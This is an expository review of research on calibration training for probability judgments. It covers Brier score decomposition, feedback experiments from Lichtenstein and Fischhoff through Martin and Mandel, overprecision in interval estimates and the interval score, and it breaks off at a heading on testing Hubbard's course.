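# Calibration training: does it work, does it last, and does it transfer?

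## What is calibration training meant to improve, and how is improvement measured?

Calibration training teaches people to put numbers on their beliefs ("80% sure", "between 2,000 and 3,000 miles") so that the numbers match how often the beliefs turn out to be true. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed attaching such a number to every weather prediction. Weather forecasters now give probabilities daily and soon see whether it rained. Other professionals get worse feedback. Kelly and Mandel note in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* that analysts find out how their judgments turned out late and only in some cases, if at all. Training is meant to make up for this in a few hours, mostly with quiz questions, because the trainer already has the answers and a trainee can get through dozens in one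 sitting.

### A typical session

Douglas Hubbard, whose firm sells a calibration course, includes a sample test in the usual format in his business book *How to Measure Anything*. Half of the test consists of statements, such as that Mars is always farther from Earth than Venus, or that a gallon of oil weighs less than a gallon of water. The trainee marks each one true or false and circles a confidence between 50% and 100%. The scale starts at 50% because anyone who gives "true" only a 40% chance should answer "false" with 60% confidence. The other half covers quantities, such as Charlie Chaplin's age at death or the air distance from New York to Los Angeles. For each one, the trainee writes a lower and an upper bound, aiming to be 90% sure that the true value lies between them.

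The trainee then checks her answers against the key. (The Mars statement is false and the oil statement is true; Chaplin died at 88; the distance is 2,451 miles.) If her confidence on ten statements averages 80%, she should get about eight right. If she gets only six, she was overconfident. Her ten ranges should contain about nine of the true values, but they might contain only five. She reviews her results, gets some advice and tries a new set of questions.

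Hubbard's online course goes through this loop six times. Kelly and Mandel report that it takes three to four hours and that its tests add up to 100 true/false and 100 interval questions. Between tests, the trainee learns ways to check how certain she is. In the "equivalent bet", she imagines two games that each pay $1,000 if she wins. She wins the first if her answer is right, and the second if a wheel stops in her favour, with a chance equal to the confidence she stated. She raises her stated confidence if she would rather bet on her answer, and lowers it if she would rather spin the wheel, until she has no preference. In the "premortem", she assumes that her answer is wrong and explains how that could have happened.

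Apps shorten the wait for feedback to seconds. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes one called Calibrate Your Judgment, built with the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Users choose among thousands of questions, receive points right after each answer and can view a graph of their record. When the answer is a range, the points depend on its width and on whether it contains the true value. Greenberg conjectures that instant points speed up learning, by analogy with animals, which learn faster when a reward follows immediately.

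### Calibration and resolution

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) give the standard definition in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review for the US Department of Defense. A person is calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true propositions among those she assigns a given probability equals that probability. A single false statement to which she gave 70% doesn't show that she is miscalibrated, but if she gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong.

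To check calibration, a researcher groups a person's answers by stated confidence and plots the share correct in each group. This graph is called a calibration curve, and a perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal. A person is overconfident at the 80% level if only 70% of those answers are right, and underconfident if 95% are. A cruder summary is bias, which is mean confidence minus the share of correct answers. A trainee who averaged 80% confidence and got six out of ten answers right has a bias of +20 percentage points.

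For 90% intervals, bias is 90% minus the percentage of ranges that contain the true value, so if five out of ten do, the bias is +40 percentage points. Psychologists call this kind of error overprecision. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy define it as excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs. They distinguish it from overestimation (thinking that one got five answers right when one got three) and overplacement (thinking oneself the best in a class when half the class did better). A two-option quiz cannot distinguish overprecision from overestimation, because being too sure of an answer is both.

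Useful probability forecasts need resolution as well as calibration. Resolution, also called discrimination, is the degree to which a person's different probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow the example of a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, since about half of the babies are boys, but the forecasts lack resolution because every child gets the same probability, and parents learn nothing about their own child's sex.

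A trainee can improve her calibration score without improving her resolution. Suppose she usually gets 70% of true/false questions right. If she gives 70% as her confidence in every answer on the next test, her calibration will look excellent, even though she has stopped distinguishing the answers she knows from the ones she guesses. Lichtenstein and colleagues anticipated this and advised trainers to show people their resolution along with their calibration.

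That advice concerns performance feedback, which tells people how their confidence compared with their accuracy over a whole set of answers ("of the statements you gave 90%, 70% were true"). Outcome feedback gives only the correct answers, so a trainee who receives nothing else has to make that comparison herself. She can't judge her calibration from a single answer, since even a calibrated person is wrong on three in ten of her 70% answers. Hubbard's course gives both kinds of feedback after every test. Stone and Opel use a separate term, environmental feedback, for lessons in the subject, such as telling a doctor that high fever goes with pneumonia. One would expect performance feedback to help people choose probabilities that match their accuracy, and subject lessons to help them tell cases apart, such as patients with and without pneumonia.

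### The Brier score and its parts

To weigh calibration and resolution together, researchers mostly use a score that Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed in 1950:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pₜ − yₜ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pₜ is the probability the forecaster gave in forecast t, and yₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Σ means the sum over all N forecasts. The score ranges from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong. It is "proper", meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating what she believes.

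Some researchers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every score and makes the worst possible score 2. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) use this method in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* to score the Good Judgment Project, their group in a US government forecasting contest. On their scale, a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not, compared with 0.01 and 0.81 on the 0 to 1 scale.

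In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated, and let K be the number of different values the forecaster used. For group k, Pₖ is the stated probability, nₖ the number of forecasts and fₖ the share of those occasions on which the event happened. The share over all N forecasts is ō. Then, with each Σ now running over the K groups:

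B = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus outcome variability. Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, averaged across groups in proportion to their size. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies differ from the overall frequency, and it is subtracted because more of it improves the score. Outcome variability is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency. It depends only on the events and is largest when they happen half the time.

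Suppose two forecasters each give a daily chance of rain for 100 days, and it rains on half of them. Forecaster A says 50% every day. Forecaster B says 90% on 50 days, and it rains on 40 of them. B says 10% on the other 50 days, and it rains on 10 of them.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variability | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
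| B: 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B, same days, now saying 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B, still saying 90% and 10%, but with 45 and 5 rainy days in the two groups | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

B's forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by 0.1 in both groups, which squares to 0.01. The observed frequencies, 80% and 20%, each differ from the overall 50% by 0.3, which squares to 0.09. So B scores 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. Although B is overconfident, B's forecasts are far more useful than A's, which are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

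Now suppose that training cures B's overconfidence completely, so that B says 80% and 20% on the same days as before. B's score falls from 0.17 to 0.16, and recalibration cannot lower it further as long as B sorts the days in the same way. The same limit applies to any forecaster, because Siegert proves that the calibration error equals the improvement she would get by replacing each probability she stated with how often the event happened when she stated it. B would gain much more by learning to distinguish rainy days from dry ones better. If it rained on 45 of the "90%" days and only 5 of the "10%" days, the score would be 0.09.

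The limit is higher for people who start out worse. If B had said 100% and 0% on the original days, the score would have been 0.20, and recalibration would have improved it by 0.04. A small change in the average can also matter a lot in a particular decision. Lichtenstein and colleagues accept that fairly large errors in probability do little harm in most practical decisions, but they give the example of a doctor choosing between two treatments, one of which is better if the patient's chance of having a certain disease is above 40%. A doctor who says 45% when the right figure is 35% picks the wrong treatment.

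The parts of the Brier score mean something different on true/false quizzes. Suppose B had answered in quiz style, calling "rain" or "no rain" each day with 90% confidence. B would be right on 80 days out of 100 and would score 0.17 as before, but the parts would be 0.01 − 0 + 0.16. Resolution would be zero because B always states the same confidence. The last term would depend on the share of correct calls, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling it "knowledge". On a quiz, resolution therefore measures how well trainees tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and their Brier scores can improve just because the second quiz was easier. For this reason, Stone and Opel prefer to ask for the probability of a fixed event.

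### Why a bias near zero can mislead

If a trainee says 70% on 50 hard questions and gets 30 right, then says 80% on 50 easy ones and gets 45 right, her mean confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, so her bias is zero. But she was ten points overconfident on the hard questions and ten points underconfident on the easy ones. People often show this pattern, which is known as the hard–easy effect.

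Forecasts raise the same problem. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the gap between a forecaster's average probability and the overall frequency of the event will often be close to zero. Forecaster B's average was 50% and it rained on 50% of days, though every forecast was too extreme. Errors can also cancel between people. Kelly and Mandel prevent this by averaging the absolute value of each person's bias, so one analyst's overconfidence cannot offset another's underconfidence. Opposite errors within one person's answers can still cancel, and a researcher needs the calibration curve or the calibration error to find them.

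Measuring calibration takes a lot of data, whether people give probabilities or ranges. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. She could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test. Shorter tests are less reliable, and a trainer who uses them may tell an overconfident trainee that she is underconfident. Chance can also make a well-calibrated person look overconfident. If someone's 90% ranges contain the true answer 90% of the time, she will still get seven or fewer right on about one in fourteen ten-question tests.

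Mixed questions also make resolution harder to interpret. Merkle and Hartman observe that, unlike the overall frequency of rain, the overall frequency of "the first answer listed" has no clear meaning across questions about share prices, epidemics and wars. They also observe that the calibration and resolution figures change with the arbitrary order in which the answers are listed.

### What the evidence has to show

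A trainee may do better on her second quiz than on her first for reasons other than the training. The second quiz may have been easier, in which case the hard–easy effect alone would shrink her overconfidence, or she may have got used to the answer sheet. Trainees therefore have to improve more than a control group of similar people, preferably assigned at random, who take the same two quizzes without the training. Stone and Opel measured change against an untrained group because even that group's scores drifted a little between tests.

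The improvement must also last. A test given right after a lesson may show little more than that people remember being told to be less sure. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, argue that any remedy for biased judgment has to last and carry over to other contexts to be effective in practice.

Transfer means improvement on untrained material, and it comes in degrees. New trivia questions are a small change from the old ones. A different subject is a bigger change, as is a switch from true/false statements to ranges. Forecasting future events is a bigger change still, and it is the skill most employers would be paying to improve.

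Kelly and Mandel give another reason why transfer matters. A course might improve people's sense of what they know, or it might only teach them a habit of lowering their stated confidence. The two effects look alike on a hard quiz, where nearly everyone starts out overconfident. On a task where people start out underconfident, a better sense of what they know would lead them to raise their stated confidence, while the habit alone would lead them to lower it and do worse.

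## Does feedback improve probability judgments in experiments, and does the gain reach other tasks?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested how much people could learn from intensive performance feedback. In each of the 11 sessions of their first experiment, participants answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. After every session, the researchers gave them their calibration graph, bias and Brier score and, according to Stone and Opel, discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. The researchers never revealed the correct answers, so nobody could improve by learning facts.

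Participants learned a great deal, but almost all of it came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of all participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the gain for 12 of the trainees. On questions of similar difficulty, their bias fell from +6.3 to +2.0 percentage points and their calibration error from 0.015 to 0.005. The drop in calibration error lowers the Brier score by 0.01, as much as forecaster B gained by switching from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%.

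Koriat and his co-authors also asked what the trainees had learned. To state a probability, a person first feels some doubt or certainty and then turns that feeling into a number. The trainees improved so fast that they had probably learned to adjust the number. But their gains did not carry over to tasks that used the same kind of answer with different content, as they should have if the trainees had simply corrected how they turned feelings into numbers.

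So Koriat and colleagues changed the first step by asking volunteers to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer before choosing one. This cut bias from +9.1 to +2.8 points without any feedback. In a follow-up, writing one reason against the chosen answer improved calibration, but writing one reason in its favour did not. The researchers judged the improvement from the full exercise to be about as large as the improvement from the 11 sessions. However, they measured it while people were still listing reasons, so the exercise may help only while people are doing it.

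### The retest against experts

For *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff invited their 24 trainees back, and 16 agreed. Six had taken 11 sessions a year earlier, and ten had taken three sessions between three and six months earlier. The researchers compared them with untrained people recruited through a state employment office and with eight experts, who were themselves and six others who had worked on probability judgment. Everyone answered 500 two-option questions about populations, distances and historical dates. The researchers dropped one trained and one untrained participant who had misread some of the instructions.

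| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Bias (percentage points) | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal: 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the lowest calibration error and claimed certainty less than half as often as the untrained group. The experts, who knew a lot about overconfidence, had all overcorrected and were underconfident.

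The trained group did no better than the untrained group on sensitivity, shown in the last row of the table, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the training lasted. To calculate sensitivity, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into an easy half and a hard half, then divided the difference in a person's mean confidence between the halves by the difference in their accuracy. Someone whose confidence rises by 10 points when their accuracy rises by 20 scores 0.5. The trained group's confidence was lower overall, but it followed the difficulty of the questions just as poorly as the untrained group's.

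A group like that looks well calibrated only on a test of the right difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test where they got 63% right, and the untrained group on one where they got about 78% right. The actual test was close to the best difficulty for the trained group, and to the 67% they had scored in their last training session. The researchers acknowledge that the trained group may have been lucky in the test they got. They also hadn't assigned people to the groups at random, and the six who had taken 11 sessions had seen the questions before, though without the answers. The retest is consistent with a lasting gain, but an easier test could have made the trained group look worse than the untrained one.

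### Which kind of feedback helps?

Participants in the 1980 training received several kinds of performance feedback at once. Benson and Önkal (1992) tested different kinds separately in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Their participants forecast 55 American college football games in each of four sessions and got feedback before the second, third and fourth. One group received outcome feedback. The others received feedback on their calibration, on their resolution, or on the covariance decomposition, a different breakdown of the Brier score. Its components include how much higher a forecaster's probabilities are when the event happens than when it doesn't, and how noisy those probabilities are.

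Only the calibration feedback clearly helped, improving calibration and reducing the tendency to state probabilities that were too high. As in the 1980 experiments, the improvement came in a single step, but here it came after two rounds of feedback, between the second and third sessions. The first round may have been less convincing because a record of 55 forecasts is much noisier than one of 200. Feedback on resolution, which tells people how badly they separate winners from losers but not how to do it better, did little more than outcome feedback.

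Benson and Önkal had no group without feedback, so their study can compare kinds of feedback but can't show how much people would have changed through practice alone. Stone and Opel included one. They showed 84 psychology students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two named periods, such as medieval and Renaissance. The students judged 100 slides, half easy and half hard, then received one of three treatments and judged 100 new slides.

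Students in the performance feedback group each got a personal calibration graph and two to five minutes of advice. The environmental feedback group got a 30-minute lecture on art history, with a practice quiz and a handout listing five to ten features of each period. The third group did an unrelated task.

| Group | Bias, hard slides | Bias, easy slides | Resolution, hard slides | Resolution, easy slides |
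|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | +18.8 → +10.6 | +4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art-history lecture | +17.6 → +18.4 | +4.1 → +11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| No feedback | +18.8 → +16.8 | +4.9 → +2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not change resolution. The lecture raised resolution but also made students more overconfident on the easy slides. Their accuracy on those slides rose from 74% to 81%, but their mean confidence rose more, from about 78% to 92%. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students thought they had learned more than they had.

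### Do calibration and resolution need separate training?

Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and resolution are distinct skills, and that a course must train each separately. Their claim about resolution is hard to dispute, since a calibration graph contains no information about medieval sculpture and is therefore unlikely to help anyone recognise it. Benson and Önkal's result with football also supports the claim. Stone and Opel discuss one exception, an experiment by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod in which performance feedback improved resolution but not calibration. They attribute this to the method, because participants could leave questions blank and the researchers excluded the blank questions, more than a third of the total, from the analysis.

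The evidence on calibration is weaker. The performance feedback group was less overconfident than the no-feedback group only on the hard slides, and that difference was only just reliable (p = 0.05). Its overall accuracy, measured by the Brier score, was not reliably better than the no-feedback group's on either set of slides, whereas the lecture group's was reliably better on the hard slides.

The treatment also mixed feedback with instruction. The experimenter advised students to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate and let them keep their notes for the second test. Afterwards, students rarely used 0% or 100%, which accounts for most of their improvement. Their mean confidence fell by about six points on the hard slides and four on the easy ones, where they ended up slightly underconfident. Following the advice to be less extreme would have produced much the same numbers, so the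 improvement is weak evidence that students learned a skill.

Teaching a subject does not always increase overconfidence. Stone and Opel describe an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people who studied samples of European and American handwriting got 71% of their judgments right, compared with 51% for people who had not. Calibration also improved among those who studied the samples, though Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed this to the hard–easy effect. These people had worked out their own rules from the samples and had less reason to think they had mastered the subject.

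The advice to give both kinds of training is sensible, but Stone and Opel did not test it, because no group in their experiment received both. A combined group would have shown whether a calibration graph can limit overconfidence while people are still learning the subject, as most professionals in training are.

### Can people learn from the answers alone?

Outcome feedback, which means telling people the answers, is easier to provide than a calibration graph, and it is the only feedback most people who make predictions get. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, reviewed the earlier experiments and found that outcome feedback tends to reduce bias when all the questions concern the same thing, but to have no effect when the questions are a mixture. In an experiment by Winman and Juslin, people judged which of two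 causes of death was more common. Their overconfidence disappeared by the fourth block of questions if they got feedback and persisted if they didn't. In an experiment by Keren, feedback had no effect on overconfidence about assorted general knowledge.

Niu and Harvey then ran two experiments. They showed people ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries. For each country, people forecast the next year's inflation and estimated the probability that their forecast would be within 20% of the true figure. In the first experiment, one of the two groups saw the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, and neither group saw it after any of the last ten.

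Both groups forecast too much inflation, by an average of 0.22 percentage points in the feedback group and 0.38 in the other. The average size of the error was the same in both groups (0.88 points), because feedback also made forecasts noisier. The feedback group was overconfident by 24 points throughout. The other group's overconfidence rose from 29 points to 38, apparently because they assumed practice was making them better. Feedback therefore mainly kept overconfidence from growing, rather than reducing it.

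In the second experiment (388 people analyzed), Niu and Harvey varied how often people received feedback. Two rounds of feedback worked as well as ten. Overall, feedback reduced overconfidence by about five points, with similar reductions for easy and hard countries. Niu and Harvey infer that people had learned roughly how often their forecasts came close, but not which forecasts were more likely to do so. Even with feedback, their confidence judgments had a Brier score of about 0.30 on the 0 to 1 scale, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

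Like Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, these participants learned quickly, gained nothing from extra feedback and remained poor at telling hard questions from easy ones. If all either group learned was to lower their confidence by a certain amount, one or two rounds of feedback would be enough.

### A large experiment that found no gain

The largest test of feedback, *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025), found that neither of two kinds of feedback improved calibration in either of its two experiments. The participants, 610 in the first experiment and 871 in the second, judged which of two large urban areas had more people and stated their confidence. A control group got no feedback. A second group learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got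 right. A third group also received a points score for each answer and, after each block, a figure for their over- or underconfidence. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to consider evidence against one's own views, were better calibrated overall, but they did not improve more than others.

The points came from the Practical scoring rule, which Greenberg designed for the app Calibrate Your Judgment. For a question with two possible answers and a stated confidence p between 50% and 99%, it gives:

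Points if right = 10 × log(2p) / log(1.98)

Points if wrong = 10 × log(2(1 − p)) / log(1.98)

A user who says 50% scores zero whether she is right or wrong. At 70% she gains 4.9 points if she is right and loses 7.5 if she is wrong. At 90% she gains 8.6 or loses 23.6, and at 99% she gains 10 or loses 57.3. Greenberg wanted right answers always to earn points and wrong answers always to lose them, because users found anything else confusing. The app caps confidence at 99% because an ordinary logarithmic score would subtract infinitely many points for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

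The scoring rule is proper, so users score highest on average by reporting their honest probabilities. A user who says 90% on questions she gets right only 70% of the time loses about one point per question on average, whereas saying 70% would gain her about 1.2. But on the seven questions in ten that she gets right, saying 90% earns her more points than saying 70% would. Greenberg meant the instant points to speed up learning, but an overconfident user is rewarded for her overconfidence on most questions and penalized for it in a few large losses, which she may blame on bad luck.

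That might explain why the points didn't help, but the participants also saw their bias after each block, the same information that seemed to work in 1980. The kind of question probably doesn't explain the result either. All the questions were about city populations, and Niu and Harvey's review suggests that feedback should work best when questions are related like this.

Starting bias is a better candidate, because people who begin close to calibrated have little to gain. City questions don't always make people overconfident. The intelligence analysts Kelly and Mandel tested on similar questions were underconfident before their course. The amount and style of training may matter too. Martin and Mandel wanted a method that could reach many people, because earlier successful training usually required intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. Still, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023),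 in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, found that less than 30 minutes of automated training modestly reduced overconfidence in football forecasts.

Participants in the 1980 and 2000 experiments had someone go through their results with them, unlike Martin and Mandel's participants. That person could explain the graph, suggest what to change and make the advice awkward to ignore. An experiment could test whether this matters by giving everyone the same figures but only half of them a coach. Until someone runs one, the null result deserves a lot of weight because it comes from nearly 1,500 people, whereas the 1980 experiments trained 24 and Stone and Opel's performance feedback group had 29.

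### Transfer from one task to another

Most of these experiments tested people on the task they had practised. Stone and Opel's students practised on art slides and were tested on more art slides, and Niu and Harvey's participants practised on one set of countries and were tested on another. The laboratory evidence on transfer therefore depends heavily on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's first two experiments. People in those experiments made up to 2,200 practice judgments, but their gain was smaller on some new tasks and disappeared on others.

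One possible explanation is that trainees must see the analogy between a new task and the one they trained on. Someone who has learned to doubt her answers about capital cities may never use that skill on an estimate at work if nothing about the estimate reminds her of the quiz. A simple remedy would be to remind people of their training when they start the new task, or to have them practise on several subjects so that they see what the problems have in common.

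The other possibility is that the lesson doesn't fit the new task, because trainees have learned only to lower their confidence, a habit Kelly and Mandel warn about. If so, a reminder before an easy test would make their calibration worse. The trained group's low sensitivity to difficulty supports this explanation. So does Kelly and Mandel's finding that analysts who improved more on ranges did not tend to improve more on true/false questions, although the course had covered both. Each explanation could be true of some people, and an experiment could distinguish between them by giving half the trainees a reminder before an easy test and a hard one.

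Lichtenstein herself later concluded, with Kadane in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They argue that a person who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes along should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards those events as independent. Suppose an analyst gives each of ten banks an 80% chance of surviving a crisis, because she thinks there is an 80% chance of a government rescue that would save them all and that without it they would all fail. Her forecasts may be reasonable, yet she knows in advance that her record won't show 80%, because either all the banks will survive or none will. If the rescue comes, a trainer who looks only at her calibration graph will tell her that she was 20 points underconfident, and her later forecasts will be worse if she listens. Quiz questions seldom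 have this problem, because the answer to one usually has no bearing on the answer to another, but forecasts about a single economy or war often do.

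## Why do interval estimates stay too narrow, and what does training do to them?

Moore and Healy report that fewer than half of people's 90% ranges contain the true value. They describe this kind of overconfidence, called overprecision, as more persistent than the others. People often underestimate their own scores on easy quizzes, so overestimation can reverse. Researchers had made overprecision larger or smaller by changing how they asked for ranges, but none of the methods they tried produced ranges that were too wide.

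Lichtenstein and colleagues discuss a $3 million report on nuclear power safety that gave 5% and 95% limits for failure rates at every level of its analysis. If the limits are too close together at each level, the errors compound instead of cancelling out.

### How much do feedback, rewards and expertise help?

Alpert and Raiffa reported the first numbers from before and after training in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, drafted in 1969. They asked students, mostly at Harvard Business School, for 98% ranges, which should miss the true value 2% of the time but missed it 46% of the time. A second group's 99.8% ranges missed 40% of the time, and a third group's ranges, bounded by values that would be "astonishingly" low or high, missed 38% of the time.

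Alpert and Raiffa then had three new groups answer ten questions, gave them a long report on their results and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (the ends of their ranges). On ten new questions, misses fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups combined and from 21% to 9% in the other. These are large gains for one round of feedback, but even the best group missed more than four times as often as it should have.

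Longer training produced similar results in other early studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues review. Students in Schaefer and Borcherding's study cut their misses from 39% to 12% over four sessions, and a group in Pickhardt and Wallace's study went from 46% to 24% over six. Pickhardt and Wallace also offered some students course credit for doing well, which made no difference. Hession and McCarthy instead urged people to check that their 50% ranges captured half of the probability. Most people who changed their ranges afterward made them narrower.

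Expertise helps some people give ranges that are wide enough. Murphy and Winkler asked weather forecasters for 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature, and the actual temperature fell outside those ranges 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in another, close to the ideal 25%. But when Staël von Holstein tested other weather forecasters on temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, their ranges were much too narrow.

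Economists also get regular feedback, but it doesn't seem to have eliminated their overconfidence. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, they assign probabilities to ranges of possible values for inflation and other indicators. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), a study of 16,559 of these forecasts found that the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. However, Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reported in 2024 that forecasters in this survey misjudged their uncertainty only when looking more than a year ahead.

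Pickhardt and Wallace saw something similar in a factory simulation game. Players' 98% ranges missed 7% of the time for events one day ahead and 32% of the time for those three days ahead. The players knew less about the more distant events but did not widen their ranges enough.

### Why don't people widen their ranges enough?

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) compare three explanations for overly narrow ranges in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*. People may underestimate how much the world varies, overestimate how much they know, or realise how little they know but not understand how much this should widen their ranges.

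To separate these, Soll and colleagues asked about quantities that vary from case to case, such as the commute of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. This question involves two kinds of uncertainty. Commutes differ, so even someone who knew the statistics perfectly couldn't say how long this worker's takes. Most people also don't know the statistics, and may be unsure whether a typical commute there takes 20 minutes or 35. Their probabilities should therefore be more spread out than the real distribution of commutes.

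In three experiments, people's probabilities were about as concentrated as the real distributions. People allowed for differences between commuters but not for their own ignorance of the typical commute. They knew they were ignorant of it, which supports the third explanation. That explanation also fits an odd result from *Wide of the Mark* (2015), in which Moore, Carter and Yang asked about chance devices, such as a board on which a ball bounces off pegs into one of several bins. People spread their probabilities more widely than the true odds, but not widely enough to be calibrated, because they were wrong about where the ball tended to land.

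If people don't know how to turn doubt into a range, researchers might be able to do it for them by asking a different kind of question. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) had people consider every possible outcome and give each a probability, which significantly reduced overprecision. Hu and Simmons (2019) give an example of such an answer: an 8% chance that the result is between 41% and 50%, a 23% chance for 51–60%, 48% for 61–70% and 21% for 71–80%. The researcher then works out the range from these probabilities.

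Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an older experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards that found a large effect of this kind. People who stated the ends of their 98% ranges missed the true value 34% of the time. Others stated the probability that a quantity exceeded given values, and the ranges implied by their answers missed only 5% of the time. But people can also infer plausible answers from the values they are given. And the economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters already answer in this way, so the format alone does not eliminate overly narrow ranges.

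### Are people just trying to be informative?

People may give narrow ranges because they want to be informative, rather than because they are overconfident. Yaniv and Foster argue in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that researchers should judge an estimate partly by how useful it is to the person who receives it. A guest who says she will arrive "between 5 and 8" is very likely to be right, but her host would rather hear "around 5:30". People used to giving up some accuracy for precision may keep doing so when a psychologist asks for a 90% range.

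In *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people give narrow ranges because they are trying to be informative. In one study, people's 99% ranges were no wider than their 75% ranges. In another, people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated that only six contained the true value. In a third, 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when people stated the whole range at once, but 57% of the time when they gave each end in answer to a separate question. They explain that a narrower range is a more informative answer to "What range does it fall in?", whereas "95% sure" is no more informative than "50% sure" as an answer to "How sure are you that it is above 60 million?"

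Moore comes closest to an answer with an experiment that doesn't ask for ranges. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (2013), Mannes and Moore had people estimate quantities when they were penalized differently for guessing too high and too low. Someone who loses more by guessing too low should guess above her best estimate, and further above it the less she knows. People adjusted less than their actual knowledge warranted. They had no reason to be informative, so at least some overprecision is real.

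Overconfidence may not fully explain why people's ranges are too narrow. Suppose people give ten 90% ranges and expect six to be right, and five are. Most of the gap between the nine that should be right and the five that are comes from how people answer the question, and only a little from how well they think they know the answer. A trainer could close most of that gap by explaining what a 90% range is and telling people to make theirs much wider, but this wouldn't make them better judges of what they know.

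### Why the hit rate is a poor target

Someone can get exactly 90% of ten 90% ranges right by answering "between zero and infinity" nine times and giving one range that is sure to miss. Dorst uses this trick to show why it is hard to reward people for honest ranges. If researchers pay for hits, people widen their ranges, and if they pay for narrow ranges, people may narrow them too much.

The interval score solves this problem by charging for both width and misses at fixed rates:

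Interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value falls outside the range

Here α is the share of ranges that should miss, which is 0.1 for 90% ranges, so each unit by which a range misses adds 20 points to its score. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true value is 100. The range 95 to 99 has a width of 4 and misses by 1, so it scores 4 + 20 = 24. The range 50 to 150 contains the true value but scores 100 because of its width. Under the hit rate, the first range is a failure and the second a success, although the first is far more useful. A narrow range still scores badly if it misses by a lot. If the true value were 120, the range 95 to 99 would score 4 + 420 = 424.

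With a rate of 20, people get the best expected score by giving the range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with 5% on each side. Raising the top of a range by one unit adds one point to the penalty for certain and saves 20 points if the true value lies beyond it, so it is worth doing when the chance of that is more than 5%. The same applies to lowering the bottom. The score depends on the units, so a researcher who averages scores for city populations and people's ages has to rescale them first, or the populations will dominate the average.

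### An independent test of Hubbard's course

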